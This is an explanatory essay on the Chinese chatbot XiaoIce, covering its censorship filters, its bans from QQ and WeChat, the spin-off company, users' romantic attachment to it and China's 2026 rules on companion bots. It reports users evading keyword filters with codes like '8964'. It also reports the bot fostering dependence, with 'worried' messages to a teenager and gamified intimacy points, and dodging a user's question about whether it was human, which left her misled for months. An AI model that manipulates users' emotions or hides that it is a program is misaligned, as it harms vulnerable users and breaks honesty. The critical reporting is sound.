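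A chatbot can scan the user's message for matches with a list of banned terms and, if it finds one, send a prepared evasion instead of searching for a reply. This works well against direct questions about known subjects, but less well against people who know the list exists. CNN describes how Chinese internet users wrote "64" or "8964" for 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen massacre. Censors eventually learn such codes and add them to the list, but a bot that refuses every message containing "64" will also refuse some harmless questions about bus routes or arithmetic homework.

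The America joke is even harder to filter, because the question and answer are offensive only in combination. State media used the phrase "China dream" constantly, and plenty of people want to visit America. A filter could block every question about the China dream, but then the bot couldn't discuss the president's favorite slogan, which could also look bad. Blocking only the wrong answers would require software that could recognize irony.

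Broad filters also produce strange conversations. When Reuters asked XiaoIce for China's population, it replied, "The nation I most most most deeply love". The question is harmless, and the word "China" probably triggered a stock patriotic reply. XiaoIce also made its filtering obvious when it asked a user about their "dark intentions" because they had mentioned Taiwan. Such evasions keep the bot from saying something worse, but they also reveal which topics are off limits, and people enjoy collecting screenshots of them.

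Experts disagreed about how censorship would affect Chinese chatbots. Wang Qingrui, an internet analyst in Beijing, told Reuters that having to learn the authorities' rules as well as how to speak was "pushing AI to a new level". Qiao Mu, a censorship expert formerly at Beijing Foreign Studies University, thought censorship might put an end to bots designed for fun. He asked This Week in Asia who would want one that repeated the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Wang's argument holds only if companies respond to the rules by improving their bots' understanding of language, but a longer list of banned words is much cheaper and makes a bot duller.

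Outsiders cannot see the filter list, so they have to infer what is on it by talking to the bot. Yizhou Xu's *Programmatic Dreams* (2018) studied the censorship of two Chinese chatbots this way, treating the bots as "interlocutors and informants". This method can show which subjects trigger an evasion on a given day, but it is much less useful for finding out why, because a bot like XiaoIce has no knowledge of its own censorship. When a user asked XiaoIce what had happened to its QQ version, it replied, "What an odd question," according to This Week in Asia. The reply could have been a prepared evasion or a line taken from a conversation between other people.

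The August 2017 removals were from QQ, although Xu's abstract places the censored bots on WeChat. Tencent's statement named QQ, and Reuters was still chatting with XiaoIce on WeChat that Friday night.

### Off WeChat for two years

WeChat also banned XiaoIce in the summer of 2019, as Harin (2019) reported on 8 July in *To Tighten Online Speech Censorship, WeChat Bans Microsoft’s Chinese Chatbot*. It was the third time Tencent had removed the bot from one of its apps. A notice on XiaoIce's WeChat page said the account had broken a rule for public accounts but did not specify what the bot had done. Neither Tencent nor Microsoft answered the South China Morning Post's questions.

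Users suspected that XiaoIce was removed from WeChat for political reasons because of what had happened in 2017, but sexual content is an equally likely cause. Sixth Tone reports that regulators had objected to both adult and political conversations, and that one user complained that the bot repeatedly sent pictures of scantily clad women. When Sixth Tone asked about the WeChat removal in 2020, Li Di, by then chief executive of the independent XiaoIce company, refused to comment.

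It is also unclear how many people the ban affected. The South China Morning Post remarked that few might miss the bot because it was "not very popular in China", a year after Microsoft had claimed 660 million users. The newspaper relied mainly on XiaoIce's low use on smart speakers, which is weak evidence because people mostly used the bot on their phones. Still, This Week in Asia had reported that XiaoIce had just over five million Weibo followers in 2017, compared with the 40 million Microsoft had claimed the year before.

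Li said on the podcast Story FM that the developers had responded to the scandals by building "an enormous filter system", which kept the bot off certain subjects, especially sex and politics, and made it "dumber". Microsoft had admitted to some filtering in 2016, so this was probably an expansion of existing controls. Li's admission that the filter made the bot dumber is believable because he had good reason to play down the damage. It also fits the bot's design, since each reply the filter removes leaves fewer good candidates. Long-term users noticed the difference and resented it.

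The same system monitored for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts. According to Li, XiaoIce would send supportive messages for several days to someone who had just been through a breakup, and no one inside or outside the company could read the conversations. Sixth Tone reports no independent check of either claim.

Shen Hong, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that top-down rules could handle real conversation. She asked what XiaoIce should say to a man who expresses hatred of women after his girlfriend rejects him, perhaps without using a banned word. Li replied that the company did not want XiaoIce to be a "moral guardian" and could only ensure that it didn't offend people. But the company had already decided what its users could discuss, and had put far more effort into subjects that could get the bot banned than into those that worried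 Shen.

On 22 September 2021 the XiaoIce company announced that the bot was available on WeChat again, more than two years after the ban. The stronger filter may have reassured Tencent, though Microsoft had also ceased to own the company in the meantime.

Chinese chatbots now write their own replies but still avoid politics. Pan and Xu put 145 political questions in Chinese to nine models from 2023 and 2025. The four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of them, while the five American models refused less than 3 percent. The gap was smaller on less sensitive subjects, which points to censorship, although the study cannot prove that regulation caused it.

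## The spin-off, romantic attachment and the product's decline, 2020–2026

On 13 July 2020, when XiaoIce had been off WeChat for a year, Microsoft announced that it would move the business into an independent company. Harry Shum, who had left Microsoft that February, became chairman, and Li Di became chief executive. Microsoft kept a small share, according to Caixin. The new company was to keep 50 to 60 staff in China and 10 in Japan, while 130 to 140 people, about two-thirds of the team, would lose their jobs.

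According to Synced's *Popular Microsoft Chatbot XiaoIce Gains Independence as a New Company*, Microsoft said it wanted to speed up "local innovation" and offer clients the customized services they had requested. It is odd to pursue those goals with a third of the staff. Some American analysts saw the move as part of Microsoft's shift from consumer products to business ones, and Caixin reported that tension between China and the United States had probably hastened it. Both explanations are plausible. XiaoIce's political troubles would also have been awkward for an American owner, though Microsoft did not mention them.

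Caixin wrote that the new company would hold all of XiaoIce's brands, products and existing contracts, whereas Synced wrote that Microsoft would license the technology to it. Both reports can be true if the company owned the brands and contracts but used Microsoft's technology under license.

### Who paid for XiaoIce

An investor told Caixin that the new company would be worth around $700 million, but was hesitating to invest because of doubts about its business model. The company still raised hundreds of millions of yuan in November 2020, and by August 2021 Bloomberg was reporting a valuation above $1 billion. According to TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di* (2024), a round in 2022 raised 1 billion yuan, and the main investors included the internet company NetEase and the venture firm GGV Capital.

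People chatted with XiaoIce for free, and most of the company's money came from businesses. It supplied them with voice assistants for phones, cars and smart speakers, and with software that wrote financial summaries. Sixth Tone reported in December 2020 that this work had brought in over 100 million yuan ($15 million), but the article also gives that sum as the value of the company's contracts, which is not the same as revenue. Even if it was all revenue, the $700 million valuation was about 47 times what the company's technology had earned by then, so investors were betting on growth.

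Li encouraged them with large claims. In 2021 he said that XiaoIce accounted for 60 percent of all human-AI interactions worldwide. Calculating that share would require counting interactions with every other AI system as well.

### Users in love

In August 2020 the company let people design their own partner, choosing a name, gender, appearance and personality. Until then, XiaoIce had presented the same teenage girl persona to everyone, though many users had already become romantically attached to her.

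Sixth Tone interviewed several of them for its December article. A young man it calls Ming Xuan has a disability that affects his walking, and he became suicidal after a relationship ended badly. He told the bot he was about to take his own life. Five minutes later, the bot replied that it would always be there for him, and he did not go through with it. Two years later, he credited XiaoIce with saving him.

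There is no reason to doubt that the reply mattered to Ming. But it offered him company and no practical help, and five minutes is a long time in an emergency. One case also can't show how the bot answered other people in the same state.

Ming also exchanged sexual messages with XiaoIce, which he said gave him confidence. Either this happened before the company introduced its filter on sexual subjects, or the filter missed the messages.

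Another user, Liu Taolei, who has brittle bone disease, began writing to XiaoIce at 16 and talked to it night after night about poetry, politics and death. He called the bot his first love. Sixth Tone reports that XiaoIce attracted a significant number of minors and does not mention any age checks.

In August 2021, the AFP reporter Laurie Chen found a different group of users. Melissa, a 26-year-old human resources manager in Beijing, had designed a "mature" virtual boyfriend called Shun after breaking up with a man who cheated on her. She said Shun relieved a lot of pressure, and she doubted that therapy was worth the price. Laura, a 20-year-old student, had fallen in love with her virtual boyfriend and was struggling to stop. Whenever she raised her feelings or suggested meeting, the chatbot changed the subject, and it took her months to accept that no real person was writing to her.

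(Users were building these partners on WeChat a month before the company announced XiaoIce's own return there. The 2019 ban therefore seems to have covered the main account and not the customized partners.)

These interviews show that some users became strongly attached to XiaoIce, but not how common this was, because people who quickly got bored with the bot were unlikely to join a fan group or appear in a feature article. Li told Sixth Tone that 75 percent of XiaoIce's Chinese users were male, about 15 percent were elderly, and most lived in small towns and villages. These are company figures, and the first is surprising because Microsoft had explained the teenage persona by saying that most "desired" users were young women. Perhaps the polite users Microsoft wanted to please were never typical of the audience, or perhaps the audience changed. Li's figures are consistent with the thousands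 of young women Chen found trading tips on XiaoIce forums, since a quarter of so large an audience is still many women.

### What kept people talking

Some of the attachment came from loneliness, but XiaoIce also encouraged it by sometimes messaging users first. When Liu skipped his usual conversation one day, it wrote that it was "very worried" and asked him to get in touch. The message was like one a friend might send, but it also served as a reminder to use the company's product.

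The customized partners also had game mechanics. Users raised their "intimacy" level, up to a maximum of three hearts, and collected points by interacting more. The points unlocked features such as a social media feed for the partner and virtual holidays where the couple could pose for selfies. A user who left would lose the points and hearts as well as the companion.

Zhou and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an older XiaoIce skill for comforting users in distress, which ran for 33 days. Like the messages XiaoIce sent after a breakup, it may well have helped, but it also reached people when they were most likely to become dependent.

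The longest conversation lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, according to The World of Chinese's *Love Bytes*, and ran to more than 7,000 turns. That is one turn every 15 seconds with no time for sleep, so several people may have shared the account or someone may have automated the typing. If it was one person, the conversation should have worried the developers, given their 30-minute timeout. Shum instead introduced it with "Incredibly" and presented it as an achievement in a talk shortly before he left Microsoft.

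Li said that use peaked between 11pm and 1am, which he took as a sign of how much people needed company. "Having XiaoIce is always better than lying in bed staring at the ceiling," he told Chen. But many of those users could have been sleeping instead.

### A "rebound" or a long-term bond

Chen Jing, who studies digital humanities at Nanjing University, warned in Sixth Tone that a bot like XiaoIce could draw vulnerable people into a form of addiction and expose them to exploitation. She thought such users were unlikely to see the danger of telling it everything. Danit Gal, an AI ethics expert at the University of Cambridge, told Chen that users "trick" themselves into believing the system returns their feelings.

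Laura's story supports Gal, although XiaoIce was partly responsible for misleading her. Changing the subject when a user suggested meeting left the illusion intact, and a plain statement that it was a program might have ended her confusion months earlier. Li acknowledged that users commonly suspected a real person was behind XiaoIce, but attributed this to the system's "very strong ability to mimic a real person".

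XiaoIce's developers, Zhou and colleagues, warned in the same paper that users might become addicted. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* reports that studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness and emotional dependence among a subset of users. That is a correlation in a different product, and lonely people may just use chatbots more.

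Li's main defense was that a virtual partner was only a "rebound" that supported people while they looked for a human one. Ming fits this description fairly well, since he was still working out, reading books on how to charm women and hoping to meet someone. But Orbiter, another user Sixth Tone interviewed, expected XiaoIce to become someone who could hold his hand one day. Li gave no figures on how many users moved on, and a product meant as a rebound would not normally reward people for staying. In January 2024 he told TMTPost that the company had always aimed to create an AI partner with a "long-term emotional bond" with people, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier defense.

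Li said that when the system detected distress, it tried to steer people toward happier subjects before they reached a crisis. That could help someone who is feeling low, but a person in serious danger may need help from another human being.

He said that the company followed the European Union's data protection rules and stored personal information separately from conversations. Separate storage would limit the damage from some leaks, but it would protect a user less if his conversations described his illness, his village and his former girlfriend, because those details could identify him without a name. XiaoIce had also long drawn most of its replies from earlier conversations, so the chats had a commercial use even if nobody at the company read them. Chen Jing similarly said that users were "giving the company a lot of power by building a relationship with it".

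Most users Sixth Tone spoke to were not interested in these risks. Liu said that privacy problems meant nothing to lonely people and that happier people could solve them. The users were angry that the company had strengthened its filter. Long-term users felt the change had damaged their relationships with XiaoIce, and Ming had collected a long list of complaints from a fan group. One member wrote that the company had used them to make the bot smarter, and added, "You made money from us. Please don't take her away."

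Critics worried mainly about what the company might learn from users. Fans had discovered that the company could also change their partner's character overnight without asking them, which was a more immediate problem.

### From companion to clones

The company gradually moved away from the single character those users loved. In September 2021 it announced its own social app, Xiaoice Island, and in May 2023 it began offering "GPT clones", chatbots modeled on their creators' personality, memories, voice and appearance. Users could pay for richer replies and voice messages. Li told TMTPost in January 2024 that users were no longer most interested in plain chatbots. By then, after six months of testing, the clones had attracted 800,000 creators. The most successful creators earned more than 100,000 yuan a month, but TMTPost does not report what a typical creator or the company earned.

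ChatGPT had meanwhile changed what people expected of a chatbot. In September 2026, Li gave his explanation of why XiaoIce fell behind in a Chinese-language interview, 凤凰网科技's *独家对话“小冰之父*. He said that Shum, who in practice controlled the company, had barred him from training large language models in China in 2023. Li borrowed computing power from Microsoft and had the Japanese team do the work instead. By the end of that year, he said, the team had built six of the ten top-ranked models on a Japanese leaderboard, including the first. Shum still would not let him buy computing power for the Chinese team.

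Li had taken a different position in public. In the January 2024 interview he criticized the race to build ever larger models, said that XiaoIce would not create "China's ChatGPT", and presented the company's restraint as good judgment. He also said that the company had been developing large-model technology since 2021 and had just registered a "Xiaoice Large Model" with the Chinese authorities. Li may have been defending in public a decision he had fought in private, and the registered model could have come from earlier work or from Japan. But the interview makes it harder to accept that Shum's veto alone kept XiaoIce out of the race.

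A lack of money may have been another obstacle. According to 凤凰网科技, the company had 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in cash in 2023. That was a tenth of the funding round it had announced the year before, and not much for competing with China's internet giants.

Li also said that the company removed him while he was investigating corruption inside it. He made this allegation after losing a fight for control, and the interview includes no outside finding that supports it. The article dates his removal to 2024, although its summary gives 2023. The later date must be right, because he was still chief executive when TMTPost interviewed him.

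### What was left by late 2026

X Eva, the company's core app, had shut down by November 2026, and most of the founding team had left. It is unclear when or why the app closed, or how much of the company's business with phone and car makers continues.

The Japanese branch developed separately. Its chatbot Rinna, once presented as a schoolgirl on LINE, gave its name to a Tokyo company run by Cliff Chen, XiaoIce's former head of research and development. According to a press release that BabyTech.jp carried with its 2024 product awards, the company supplied the language model for a talking character that remembers earlier conversations. The customer was an education business with 70 preschool locations in Japan.

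Li presented his new company, Nextie, at a startup event in December 2025. It had seven people when 凤凰网科技 visited, and on 17 September 2026 it opened its first product, Xiaotuanzi, for testing. Users interact with a group of AI characters that have tempers, can refuse requests and can vote one another out. Li now thinks that using emotional intelligence just to make a virtual boyfriend is too small an ambition. Fans had begged him not to take XiaoIce away. He said he no longer grieved for her, because whatever he was working on was XiaoIce.

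### China's rules on human-like AI

By the time Xiaotuanzi appeared, the Chinese government had begun to regulate companion bots directly. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (TechNode, 2026), which took effect on 15 July. The measures ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*.

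*'I still miss him'*, an Associated Press report (Fu, 2026), gives further details of the rules. A service may not manipulate people's feelings in ways that could lead them into questionable decisions, or produce content that might trigger extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors. It must warn users against relying on it too much, and it may not have "replacing social interaction" as an objective.

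Several of XiaoIce's old features would be hard to defend under such rules, particularly the worried messages it sent to a teenager who had stayed away. Li's "rebound" argument, that the bot helps users return to other people, would fit the rules better. There is no evidence that the rules caused X Eva to close.

The rules did affect larger companies. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, would shut down user-made characters on the day the rules took effect. TechNode noted only that the dates coincided, but Fu reports that the companies acted to comply. Doubao hosted more than 8 million such characters in 2024.

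The rules do not seem to have required a complete withdrawal, since ByteDance invited Doubao's users to move their characters to Maoxiang, another of its apps. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June. ByteDance may have decided that emotional dependence would be easier to police in a specialist app than in a general-purpose assistant with so many users.

Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told Fu that China tends to regulate before problems arise, and pointed to suicides in the United States among young people who had used AI companions. Some users suspected that the government really wanted women to leave their virtual boyfriends and have children. That suspicion is widespread, but the only evidence Fu offers for it is China's general policy of encouraging births.

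One woman's experience helps explain the regulators' concern. She modeled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that it made her cling to the past instead of moving on, the opposite of what Li said a virtual partner should do. Yet losing the character hurt her badly, and she paid another platform to make a replacement.

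Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, argued that platforms should let people save their memories, move their characters elsewhere and mourn them. Doubao and Qwen let users view and copy their old chats only until 15 October.
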